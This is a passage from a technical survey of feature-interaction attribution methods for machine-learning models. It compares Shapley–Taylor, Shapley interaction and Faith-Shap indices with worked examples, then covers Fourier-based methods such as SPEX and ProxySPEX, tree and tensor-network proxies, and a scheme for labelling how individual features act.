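Suppose we keep each of the other two checks independently with probability $t$. The pair's difference is 1 with probability $t^2$ and otherwise 0, so its expected value is $t^2$. The pair scores differ because each index averages this expected value over $t$ from 0 to 1 with different weights. For contrast, the table includes an OR model, which outputs 1 if the applicant passes at least one of the four checks. For this model, the pair's difference is −1 when both other checks are absent and otherwise 0, so its expected value is $-(1-t)^2$.

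| Index | Weight on $t$ | Pair score in the AND | Pair score in the OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | $2(1-t)$ | 1/6 | −1/2 |
| 2-SII | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | $6t(1-t)$ | 3/10 | −3/10 |

Shapley–Taylor gives the most weight to situations where few other features are present. This makes the interaction in the AND look weak, because it appears only when all the other features are present, and makes the interaction in the OR look strong. The other two indices give the same weight to the case where no other features are present as to the case where all of them are. Faith-Shap gives the most weight to situations where about half of the other features are present, while 2-SII gives equal total weight to each possible number of other features present.

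Once we know the pair score, efficiency and symmetry determine the score of a single check. If each pair gets $p$, the four checks split the remaining $1 - 6p$ equally, so each gets $(1 - 6p)/4$, which gives 0, −1/4 and −1/5.

Passing a check never lowers the output in this model. The negative single scores correct for pair scores that add up to too much. An applicant with three passes has three pairs, whose 2-SII scores add up to 1, although the model's output is 0. The three single scores subtract 3/4, which brings the prediction down to 1/4. A person who saw −1/4 next to "income check" in a chart could easily conclude that passing it had hurt the application. Software that displays these scores should explain that the single score is only part of the feature's effect.

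Splitting each pair's score equally between its two members gives each check a total of 1/4 under all three indices. The three indices give the same totals for every model, because the totals satisfy the four axioms that determine the Shapley value and so must be Shapley values. The indices differ in how much of each feature's total they attribute to interactions.

### What the indices find, and where they mislead

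Interaction scores pick up combinations that make sense. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley–Taylor to a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In a sentence about fans of whodunits who "won't be disappointed", the negation had an interaction worth 0.778 of the total change in output. Tsai and colleagues found a similar case with the language model BERT, in a review that said "Never forgot" about a film. Each word had a negative effect on its own, but their interaction of 0.818 pushed the prediction strongly towards a positive review. In a model of house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most large interactions opposed the features' individual effects. They suspect that the features were correlated and so partly repeated one another.

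These examples show that the scores can be informative, but not which index is best, since a negation this clear would probably stand out under any of them. Arguments for one index over another rely mostly on small constructed models.

Dhamdhere and colleagues give two examples against the Shapley interaction index. In the first, the output is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$. Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$, which is what most people would expect. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, so the pairs together get one and a half times the joint effect. Subtracting half of each pair's score from the Shapley value of each feature in it leaves each feature with $1 - c/6$. (The paper prints $1 - c/3$, but its own formula gives $1 - c/6$.) When $c$ is greater than 6, all three features get negative main effects, even though each of them always raises the output.

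Their other model is a majority vote. With three voters, the output is 1 if at least two are in favour. The Shapley interaction index gives 0 to every pair, although no voter can make the output 1 alone, and gives −2 to the set of all three. As the number of voters grows, the sum of the index over all sets diverges and alternates in sign, even though the model's output never exceeds 1. Shapley–Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair and 0 to each voter, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the intuitive answer.

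The index is zero because it gives equal weight to two cases that cancel. If the third voter is against, a pair's difference is 1, because each needs the other. If the third voter is in favour, the difference is −1, because one more vote is enough. Faith-Shap also gives these pairs zero, for the same reason. Shapley–Taylor's score for them is positive only because it gives twice as much weight to the case where the third voter is against. That score doesn't show that the two voters are sometimes substitutes. Averaging over contexts can hide an interaction, just as averaging over inputs can, and no choice of weights prevents this for every model.

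Tsai and colleagues reply with an example in which Shapley–Taylor gives misleading scores. Eleven people can work on a task that nobody can do alone. Once at least two take part, each person adds 1 to the payoff and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the rule that generated the payoffs. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone produces nothing. The pairs must then account for the entire payoff of 5.5, so each of the 55 pairs gets +0.1, which wrongly suggests that pairs cooperate. If the loss per pair is 0.2, the payoff for all eleven people is 0 and so is every Shapley–Taylor score, even though groups of two to ten produce a positive payoff.

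This is a serious problem for Shapley–Taylor when single features have little effect on their own, as is often true of words in a text or patches of a photograph. But the example also suits Faith-Shap unusually well. Scores for individuals and pairs fit the model perfectly except for the payoffs for one person, which is when a regression does best.

### Measuring interactions across a whole model

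The indices so far explain one prediction, but statisticians had long studied interactions across entire datasets. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) begins its history of this research with agricultural experiments at Rothamsted in 1843. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher argued that researchers must vary several factors together, since changing one at a time cannot reveal how they interact. He also developed the analysis of variance, or ANOVA, which divides the variation in an outcome among individual factors and their combinations.

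The usual definition of interaction in this tradition is broader than having a non-zero dividend. A set of features interacts in a function if we cannot write the function as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of those features. If a set interacts, so does every subset of it. Each pair of checks in the bank's model therefore interacts, although its dividend is zero. This gives some support to indices that report a positive score for the pair even when they could also score larger sets.

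In 2008, Friedman and Popescu introduced the H-statistic to measure the strength of an interaction across a dataset. It starts from partial dependence. To compute $PD_j$, fix feature $j$ at some value, let the other features take the values they have in the data, and average the model's outputs. $PD_{jk}$ does the same with two features fixed. After shifting each of these functions so that its average is zero, the statistic for $n$ data points is

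$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[ PD_{jk}(x_j^{(i)}, x_k^{(i)}) - PD_j(x_j^{(i)}) - PD_k(x_k^{(i)}) \bigr]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} PD_{jk}(x_j^{(i)}, x_k^{(i)})^2}$$

If the two features don't interact, their joint curve is the sum of the separate ones and $H$ is 0. If neither feature has any effect of its own on average, $H$ is 1.

If the four kinds of patient (neither symptom, fever only, cough only, both) are equally common, their sickness scores of 0, 5, 5 and 2 average 3. Patients with fever average 3.5 and those without it 2.5, so fever's own curve moves only half a point above or below the average, and so does cough's. Subtracting the average and both centred curves from the scores leaves −2, 2, 2 and −2. The squares of these numbers add up to 16, and the squares of the centred outputs (−3, 2, 2 and −1) add up to 18, so $H^2$ is 16/18, or about 0.89, and $H$ is about 0.94.

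$H$ is a proportion, so it can be compared between models easily, but it is also easy to misread. If we divided every sickness score by a thousand, the interaction would become negligible but $H$ would stay the same. Pairs that hardly affect any prediction can therefore rank highest by $H$.

Functional ANOVA performs the same separation for all sets at once:

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

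Each component averages to zero over each of its features. When the features are independent, this makes the decomposition unique, and the variances of the components add up to the variance of the model's output. For the sickness score, 4.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 + 4, where 4 is the variance of the interaction, so the interaction's share is again 0.89. For a patient with both symptoms, the score decomposes as 2 = 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2, where 3 is the average score, each 0.5 is the effect of one symptom, and −2 is the interaction.

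The interaction for this patient was −8 before and is now −2, with the same model, because symptoms are removed differently. Earlier, removing a symptom meant setting it to "absent", whereas functional ANOVA averages over patients with and without it. So how features are removed can matter more than which index is used. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes a related point about Shapley–Taylor. The index gives no credit to a feature the model ignores if the replacement values for removed features don't depend on the remaining features, but it can give it credit if they do.

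### When the indices agree

A generalized additive model of order $n$ is a sum of functions that each use at most $n$ features. With $n = 1$, the model adds up the values of one curve per feature, and the curves can have any shape. Bordt and von Luxburg show that k-SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap of order $n$ all give the same scores for such a model if the replacement values are chosen without regard to the remaining features. These scores are the values of the model's own components. If the features are independent, they are also the values of the functional ANOVA components.

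Ordinary Shapley values are the case $n = 1$. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this case by training an additive model on census data about travel to work. The Kernel SHAP scores for one feature lay almost exactly on that feature's curve in the model, including its steps. When replacement values take account of the remaining features, the result requires the features to be independent. Correlation alone can put a pair term into the value function, as it did for the sum of two copied features.

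Under the conditions of the theorem, if two of the indices give different scores at order 2, the model must contain interactions of order 3 or more. Agreement between the indices doesn't rule out such interactions. For the majority vote among three people, 2-SII and Faith-Shap both give 1/3 to each voter and 0 to each pair, even though the dividend for all three voters is −2.

Bordt and von Luxburg compared feature interactions in four types of classifier on four small datasets. Additive models without interactions did fairly well, although on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples, tended to be less accurate than the additive models but had very high-order interactions. We can easily explain their predictions by showing those examples. A model with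 complicated interaction scores may therefore still be easy to explain in another format.

High-order interactions are also difficult to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to estimate the interactions in a checkerboard function, which alternates between 0 and 1 from square to square and contains a single interaction among all its relevant features. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it accurately, even with up to a million samples for each value of $v$. With too few samples, their estimates also included lower-order interactions that the function did not contain.

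*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) gives a bound that helps explain this. If every value of $v$ is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the error is at most $2\varepsilon$ for a Shapley value, $4\varepsilon$ for the interaction score of a pair, and $2^k\varepsilon$ for that of $k$ features, which is $128\varepsilon$ for seven features. An explanation with high-order scores should include some measure of their uncertainty, or readers may mistake noise for structure.

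### Interactions from gradients

A more direct test works for smooth models. If the effect of $x_i$ depends on $x_j$, the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$ is nonzero somewhere. Tsang and colleagues point out that this test fails for many neural networks. A network built from the common ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$, consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, even if its features interact strongly.

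Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee proposed in 2020, use second derivatives to explain a single prediction. The method applies integrated gradients twice. It first computes feature $i$'s attribution, then treats that attribution as a function of the input and computes how much each feature $j$ contributes to it. For ReLU networks, Janizek et al. replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing the explanation.

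The result is a matrix like that of the SHAP interaction values, except that its diagonal can include part of the interaction between features. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the attribution of $x_1$ is $x_1x_2/2$. Applying integrated gradients again splits this equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so all four cells of the matrix are 1/4. Half the output is therefore on the diagonal, as if each feature had contributed separately, although neither feature changes the output while the other is 0. The SHAP matrix has 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 in each of the other cells.

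### Is the choice of index a choice of answer?

Even in the bank's simple four-feature model, each check scores 0, −1/4 or −1/5, depending on an option in the software. Someone who wants the individual checks to look irrelevant can choose Shapley–Taylor, and readers of the chart would have no way of knowing. Sarpong and Commey make a general version of this objection to attribution methods for single features. They argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms we prefer. The objection is stronger for interactions, because the usual four axioms no longer single out one answer.

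Dhamdhere and colleagues can reply that a Shapley–Taylor score below the top order always measures what a set of features adds when no others are present, so raising the maximum order from 2 to 3 or 4 never changes the score of a single feature. They concede that scores at the top order mix interactions of that size with larger ones. Raising the maximum order reduces this mixing but makes the explanation longer.

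Tsai and colleagues object to that fixed meaning because it ignores how a feature behaves together with other features. They consider the interaction distribution axiom less natural than the original four and prefer to judge scores by how well they reproduce the model. Anyone can check this, but someone still has to choose the weights for the regression. Weighting every subset equally gives another index, Faith-Banzhaf, which is not efficient. In the bank's model it gives each check −1/4 and each pair 1/4, and together with its constant term these scores predict 0.69 for an applicant who passes everything.

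The Shapley interaction index gives a pair of features the same score whatever the maximum order. Tsai and colleagues count this as a defect, but it lets researchers compute the values once and derive other explanations from them. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, compute the index for this purpose and note that k-SII scores follow directly from it. Bordt and von Luxburg present k-SII as a sequence that a person can extend until the scores include all the interactions in the model. They do not claim that Shapley-based explanations suit every function.

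Faith-Shap is the better choice if the scores must approximate the model, for instance to predict its output when some features are missing. Shapley–Taylor suits someone who wants to know what small groups of features do by themselves. In either case, the chart should state the index, the maximum order and how features were removed, and report how closely the scores reproduce $v$. A poor fit would mean that much of the model's behaviour comes from interactions above the maximum order, which the indices can treat differently.

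At order 4, all three efficient indices agree on the bank's model, giving 1 to the set of four checks and 0 to every other set. This explanation fits on one line, but with ten features, finding it requires computing 385 scores, one for each set of one to four features.

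## Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs

Scoring every set of up to four features is feasible for ten features, but the words of a 300-word film review form about 335 million such sets. The number of sets of up to $d$ features grows roughly as $n^d$, where $n$ is the number of features, so a text twice as long has about sixteen times as many sets of four words. Methods that score every set soon become too slow. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) explained a classifier of film reviews. They could compute fourth-order Faith-Shap scores only for texts of up to 15 words, and pair scores only for texts of up to 63.

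Algorithms for longer inputs can skip most of the sets because trained models tend to show three regularities: only a few interactions are large, most of the large ones have low order, and a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among its subsets. Not every function has all three. The XOR of 300 inputs has a single large interaction, but it is of order 300 and none of its smaller subsets interact.

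### The Fourier transform of a value function

Kang and colleagues search for Fourier coefficients, which describe a value function in a different way from dividends. Each set of features $T$ has one coefficient, and the coefficients together give back every output:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

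We compute $F(T)$ by flipping the sign of the model's output for each subset that contains an odd number of $T$'s members, then averaging the outputs over all subsets. The table shows this calculation for the function 2·AND, which outputs 2 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

| Features kept | Output | Sign for ∅ | Sign for {1} | Sign for {2} | Sign for {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
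| none | 0 | + | + | + | + |
| 1 | 0 | + | − | + | − |
| 2 | 0 | + | + | − | − |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | + | − | − | + |
| **Coefficient** | | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

The coefficient of the empty set is the average output. The coefficient of a single feature is minus half the average change in output when we add that feature. Here, adding feature 1 changes the output by 0 or 2, for an average of 1, so its coefficient is −½.

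The Fourier version needs more non-zero terms for this function, which has only one non-zero dividend, but it handles noise better. Errors in the outputs can add up in a high-order dividend, as they do in other high-order scores, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average, so small errors stay small. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which searched for dividends directly, failed in practice because errors added up in this way.

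The squares of the coefficients also add up to the mean squared output, so we know what it costs to leave one out. The usual measure of faithfulness is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat v(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \bar v\bigr)^2}$$

where $\hat v$ is the explanation's prediction and $\bar v$ is the average output. If we drop the pair's coefficient from 2·AND, $R^2$ falls from 1 to 2/3, and no additive explanation can do better. The Shapley values reach only 1/3.

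We can convert Fourier coefficients to the usual scores after the search, so nobody has to choose an index beforehand. For dividends and Shapley values, the formulas are

$$m(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T), \qquad \phi_i = -2 \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

For 2·AND they give a dividend of 4 × ½ = 2 for the pair and a Shapley value of −2 × (−½) = 1 for each feature, as before. The Shapley interaction index has a similar formula:

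$$I_S = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{\substack{T \supseteq S \\ |T|-|S|\ \text{even}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}$$

Only coefficients of odd order count towards a Shapley value. The XOR of two features has a coefficient of ½ for the empty set, −½ for the pair and 0 for each single feature, so both Shapley values are zero.

### SPEX: identifying interactions by their signs

Kang and colleagues' algorithm, SPEX, relies on the first two regularities. It starts with eight random masks and runs the model on all 256 combinations of them. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, and each of the $2^n$ coefficients goes into exactly one of them. If only a few coefficients are large, many totals contain just one large coefficient.

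SPEX next identifies the set of features $T$ that the coefficient $F(T)$ belongs to. It repeats the 256 runs after switching the same features in every mask, so that those that were kept are masked and those that were masked are kept. This reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if $T$ contains an odd number of the switched features. For example, switching features 1 and 4 reverses the sign for {1, 2} but not for {1, 4}. Repeating this with several patterns of switched features gives a sequence of signs that identifies $T$.

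Small coefficients in the same total can make some of the signs wrong. SPEX therefore takes its patterns from an error-correcting code, so the decoder can recover $T$ despite a few errors. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from the totals, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its total, and continues until it finds no more. It uses three independent draws of the starting masks because coefficients that share a total in one draw will probably be separated in another.

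With these settings, SPEX needs 27,648 masks for 37 to 92 inputs and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 inputs, so the number of masks grows slowly with the number of inputs. For 8 to 11 inputs it needs 16,128 masks, although at most 2,048 different subsets exist, so it only makes sense when there are many inputs.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, and on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that answered questions from two datasets. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several encyclopedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting and adding. For both datasets, $v(S)$ measures how likely the model still is to give its original answer. The table shows the average $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks per input.

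| Task and input size | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Coefficients SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 209 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | 100 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | 82 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | 73 |

A negative $R^2$ means the explanation predicts worse than guessing the average output every time. This counts against using SHAP scores to predict masked outputs, which is not their purpose. The scores have to sum to the full output, and sampling error probably worsens the results for long texts.

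For the longest reviews, fewer than 100 coefficients account for 71% of the variation in the output, which is good evidence that a few interactions dominate. The true number of interactions could still be much larger, since SPEX finds only coefficients that stand out from the rest.

The test masks also limit what we can conclude from $R^2$. A random mask keeps each word with probability one half, so nearly every test version of a 300-word review has between 120 and 180 words left. A high $R^2$ shows that the explanation works for texts with about half their words missing. It is weaker evidence of what happens when we remove two or three words from the full text, which is what a reader usually wants to know.

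In HotpotQA, people marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's top interactions matched these labels better than those of Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three marked sentences.

Kang and colleagues also examined a mistake by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain "you", who hadn't stretched. When asked whether it was true that "you should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that a four-way interaction among the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the model was answering the familiar version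 of the problem.

The 3-billion-parameter Llama model did about as badly, with 11.8% correct. For this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, about stretching. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, as the SPEX scores suggested, even though the sentence gives another reason to leave the lever alone and losing it should make the question harder. This result is better evidence for the scores than a plausible explanation of the words would be, but it comes from a single puzzle.

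### ProxySPEX: trees that stand in for the model

Tens of thousands of model calls are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by using the third regularity, which they first checked with SPEX. They ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until $R^2$ exceeded 0.9, and listed the largest coefficients. They then scored each set on the list by removing one feature at a time and finding the fraction of the resulting sets that were also on the list. If the list is ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets score 1. The last scores ½, because {1} is on the list and {3} is not. The average score, called the subset rate, is 7/8. In the real models, the subset rate was consistently above 80%.

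The figure is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a single feature scores 1 whenever the empty set is on the list, which gives a purely additive model a rate of 100%. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list got longer but still supported the regularity.

ANDs and ORs also satisfy the subset condition automatically in Fourier form, since every subset of their inputs has a non-zero coefficient, but XOR does not. A high subset rate therefore fits Schwenke and Atzmueller's untested suggestion that XOR is rare in practice.

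Decision trees are good at learning functions with this structure, because a tree reaches a combination of features by splitting on one feature at a time. ProxySPEX uses them as a cheap proxy for the model:

1. Draw random masks and run the model on each. For $n$ features, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ masks, which is about 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Their inputs show which features each mask keeps, and their target is the model's output.
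3. Extract the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.
5. Optionally, refit the remaining coefficients to the original outputs by regression, if cross-validation shows that this helps.

The extraction works upwards from the leaves. A leaf has one coefficient, its value, which belongs to the empty set. At a split on feature $i$, we take each set's coefficients from the "absent" and "present" branches. Their average becomes the coefficient of that set, and half their difference ("absent" minus "present") becomes the coefficient of the set with $i$ added.

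A tree for 2·AND can split on feature 1 and then, if that feature is present, on feature 2. The lower split has leaves of 0 and 2, so its coefficients are 1 for ∅ and −1 for {2}. The other branch of the upper split is a leaf of 0. Combining the two branches gives ½ for ∅, −½ for {1}, −½ for {2} and ½ for {1, 2}, as in the table. For many trees, we add up their coefficients.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. For the images they used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture and a text match. ProxySPEX was about as faithful as SPEX with a tenth of the model calls. It was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear regression that sets unimportant coefficients to zero, and it kept improving with more masks after LASSO had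 stopped. ProxySPEX ran about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP.

The trees do less well when the third regularity fails, as they did in a simulation with ten randomly chosen interactions of order 5 and no interactions among their subsets. A low $R^2$ on new masks would reveal the problem.

### Interactions between attention heads

The features can also be parts of the model itself. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and studied three consecutive layers (96 heads) at a time. They removed a head by setting its output to zero. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history.

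They measured accuracy for 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one processor. They then used ProxySPEX and LASSO to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO or the best of 5,000 random choices. This held for early, middle and late layers. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the effect in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

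This check is useful because it tests the interactions by acting on them. But it covers only one school subject and has so few test questions that each one accounts for almost a percentage point of the score.

### Exact interactions in tree ensembles

Once trees stand in for the model, the method's speed depends partly on how quickly we can read interactions from them. The Fourier extraction produces up to about $4^d$ coefficients for a tree of depth $d$, or 64 at depth 3 and 65,536 at depth 8. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) avoid this by going through the leaves one by one, extending an algorithm that Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published in 2023.

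Each leaf has a value $c$, a set $R$ of features that must be present to reach it, and a set $L$ of features that must be absent. For that leaf, every set that consists of all of $R$ and any subset of $L$ has a dividend of $c$ if it includes an even number of features from $L$, and $-c$ if it includes an odd number.

In the sickness example, the leaf for fever without cough has the value 5, so it contributes 5 to fever and −5 to the pair. The leaf for cough without fever contributes 5 to cough and −5 to the pair, and the leaf for both symptoms contributes 2 to the pair. The totals are 5 for fever, 5 for cough and −8 for the pair, the same dividends we found earlier.

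The same idea gives exact scores when the model we are explaining is itself made of trees and removed features take their values from a background case. For each leaf, a feature belongs to $R$ if only its value in the case we are explaining leads down the path to that leaf, and to $L$ if only its background value does. The final scores are averages over many background cases.

Computing one interaction takes time proportional to the size of the trees, whatever their depth. Features that never appear on the same path have no interaction, so we can skip those combinations. In tests on nine datasets, this method was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than Fourier extraction, except in some tests of three-way interactions in very shallow trees, where Fourier extraction was slightly faster.

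### ProxySHAP: correcting the proxy

Exact scores for the proxy are still only estimates for the original model. ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, can add a correction. Because the indices are linear, the score for the model equals the score for the proxy plus the score for the difference between them:

$$I_S(v) = I_S(\hat v) + I_S(v - \hat v)$$

ProxySHAP computes the first term exactly from the trees and estimates the second as a weighted average of the proxy's errors on the masks it has already used. If the masks covered every subset, the result would be exact.

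With fewer masks, the correction can make the estimates worse. For Shapley interactions of order $k \ge 2$, with $n$ features and $m$ masks, the correction's variance can grow in proportion to $n^{k-1}/m$. With 60 features, this bound is sixty times as large for triples as for pairs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$.

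In a comparison on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error in its interaction scores, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, sometimes had lower error on pairs when there were about 30 features and many masks.

Much of ProxySHAP's advantage over ProxySPEX seems to come from pruning. In this comparison, ProxySPEX kept only its largest coefficients, enough to account for 95% of the sum of squared coefficients. As Thies and colleagues raised this threshold, its scores approached ProxySHAP's. A Shapley interaction score can depend on many small coefficients, so dropping them hardly affects $R^2$ but can distort the interaction score. The comparison therefore favours ProxySHAP for estimating a particular index, but doesn't show that ProxySPEX's shorter explanation is less faithful to the model's outputs.

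The largest datasets had up to 1,776 features, but their models were tree ensembles, which should be easy for a tree-based proxy to imitate. For most of the neural networks in the comparison, exact scores were available only up to 25 features. In a separate test on CLIP with about 60 to 72 features, ProxySHAP without the correction beat ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. The correction made it about ten times slower without improving the result.

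### Tensor networks

Tensor networks, like trees, can serve as proxies. We can arrange the $2^n$ outputs of a value function in a table with $n$ dimensions, one for each feature, and a tensor network approximates this table by linking many small ones. The size of the links limits how much one part of the network can depend on another. Heidari and colleagues use such a network to compute Shapley values and interactions quickly.

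The method lets features be partly present. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the degrees to which fever and cough are present, the sickness score becomes $5z_1 + 5z_2 - 8z_1z_2$. When both features are present to degree $t$, the score's rate of change with $z_1$ is $5 - 8t$. Averaging this over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives 1, the Shapley value of fever. For $n$ features, the rate of change is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$, so $n$ values of $t$ are enough to determine it.

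On small neural networks with 8 to 10 features, this method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at similar accuracy. But accuracy fell quickly as interactions involved more features. On a diabetes dataset, the cosine similarity with the exact scores, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was 0.99 for single features, 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for triples. KernelSHAP-IQ did about as badly on pairs and triples with 1,000 model calls, though with ten features, 1,024 calls would have given the exact answer. Heidari and colleagues also tested functions with up to 100 features, but measured how well the method found the important single features, not their interactions.

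A tensor network can do better when its structure matches the problem. Heidari and Rabusseau explain models of molecules with a tensor network that has one small table per atom and a link for each chemical bond. On molecules with up to 20 atoms from a dataset of mutagenic compounds, the similarity was 0.99 for single atoms and 0.97 for pairs. The method reached a similarity of 0.95 for single atoms with 10 to 100 times fewer model calls than sampling methods.

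Training the network takes time, however. In one comparison, a single round of explanations took 198 seconds, against 12 for GraphSHAP-IQ, a method designed for graph neural networks. After 50 rounds on the same molecules, the network had taken 301 seconds in total and GraphSHAP-IQ 579. With a faster training set-up, the two methods' total times were equal after about five rounds, but GraphSHAP-IQ was still faster for a single explanation per molecule.

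### Larger models and longer explanations

The language models in these tests are small by the standards of late 2026. The largest of known size are the question-answering models in *ProxySPEX*, which have 8 billion parameters according to the paper's main text but 3 billion according to its appendix. The subset rate above 80% comes from DistilBERT and CLIP, which are much smaller. The most capable current models may have more interactions, and those interactions may come with their subsets less often.

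The number of calls depends on the length of the input, so a larger model needs more compute per explanation only because each call needs more. Explaining a single output for a 300-word text with 4,900 masked versions still means processing about 1.5 million words of input.

The result may also be hard to read. Two hundred coefficients are a tiny fraction of the $2^{300}$ possible, but still twenty times as many numbers as SHAP's default bar chart shows. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single-feature scores, and call for better ways to display and process them. Fourier coefficients are especially hard to interpret because the sign of each one's contribution depends on whether an odd or even number of its features are present. Converting the coefficients to dividends first makes them easier to read.

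## Telling kinds of feature relation apart

Two quite different feature relations can have interaction scores with the same sign and size. Sejong Oh gives an example in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* with two independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A feature is active if it is above 0.5, and removing it means averaging the output over the feature's possible values. The interaction score is the same for a model that computes an OR when both features are active and a model that computes an AND when only feature 1 is active.

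| Model and input | Output with neither kept | Only 1 kept | Only 2 kept | Both kept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both active | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| AND, feature 2 inactive | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

In the OR, each feature can substitute for the other. In the AND, feature 1 has no effect because feature 2 doesn't meet its condition. If the output were a loan decision, the first applicant would have been approved with either qualification alone and the second would have been rejected because of feature 2, yet both explanations would show −0.25.

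### Six labels for how a feature acts

Oh separates such cases by comparing what a feature does alone with what it does alongside the others. The method needs a background row, which is another case drawn from the training data, and runs the model on four inputs:

- the case to be explained
- the same case with feature $i$ replaced by its value in the background row
- the background row with only feature $i$ taken from the case
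- the background row itself

Averaged over many background rows, the outputs are $v(N)$, $v(N \setminus \{i\})$, $v(\{i\})$ and $v(\varnothing)$. They give four effects:

$$A = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad B = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$
$$C = v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad D = B - A$$

$A$ is the standalone effect of feature $i$, $B$ is its effect in context, and $C$ is the effect of the remaining features. $D$ is the interaction between feature $i$ and the remaining features taken as one block.

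The labels also need a threshold $\tau$, the smallest effect that counts as relevant. By default it is a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's outputs on the background rows. The feature gets the first label whose condition holds:

1. **Inactive:** neither $A$ nor $B$ is larger than $\tau$ in size.
2. **Standalone:** $D$ is no larger than $\tau$, or than a tenth of the larger of $A$ and $B$, again in size.
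3. **Reversed:** $A$ and $B$ are both larger than $\tau$ in size and have opposite signs.
4. **Amplified:** $B$ is larger than $A$ in size.
5. **Redundant:** the remaining features move the output in the same direction as $A$, by at least half the size of $D$.
6. **Gated:** none of the above.

In both of the models above, $\tau$ is about 0.04.

| Feature | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
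| Feature 1 in the OR | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | redundant |
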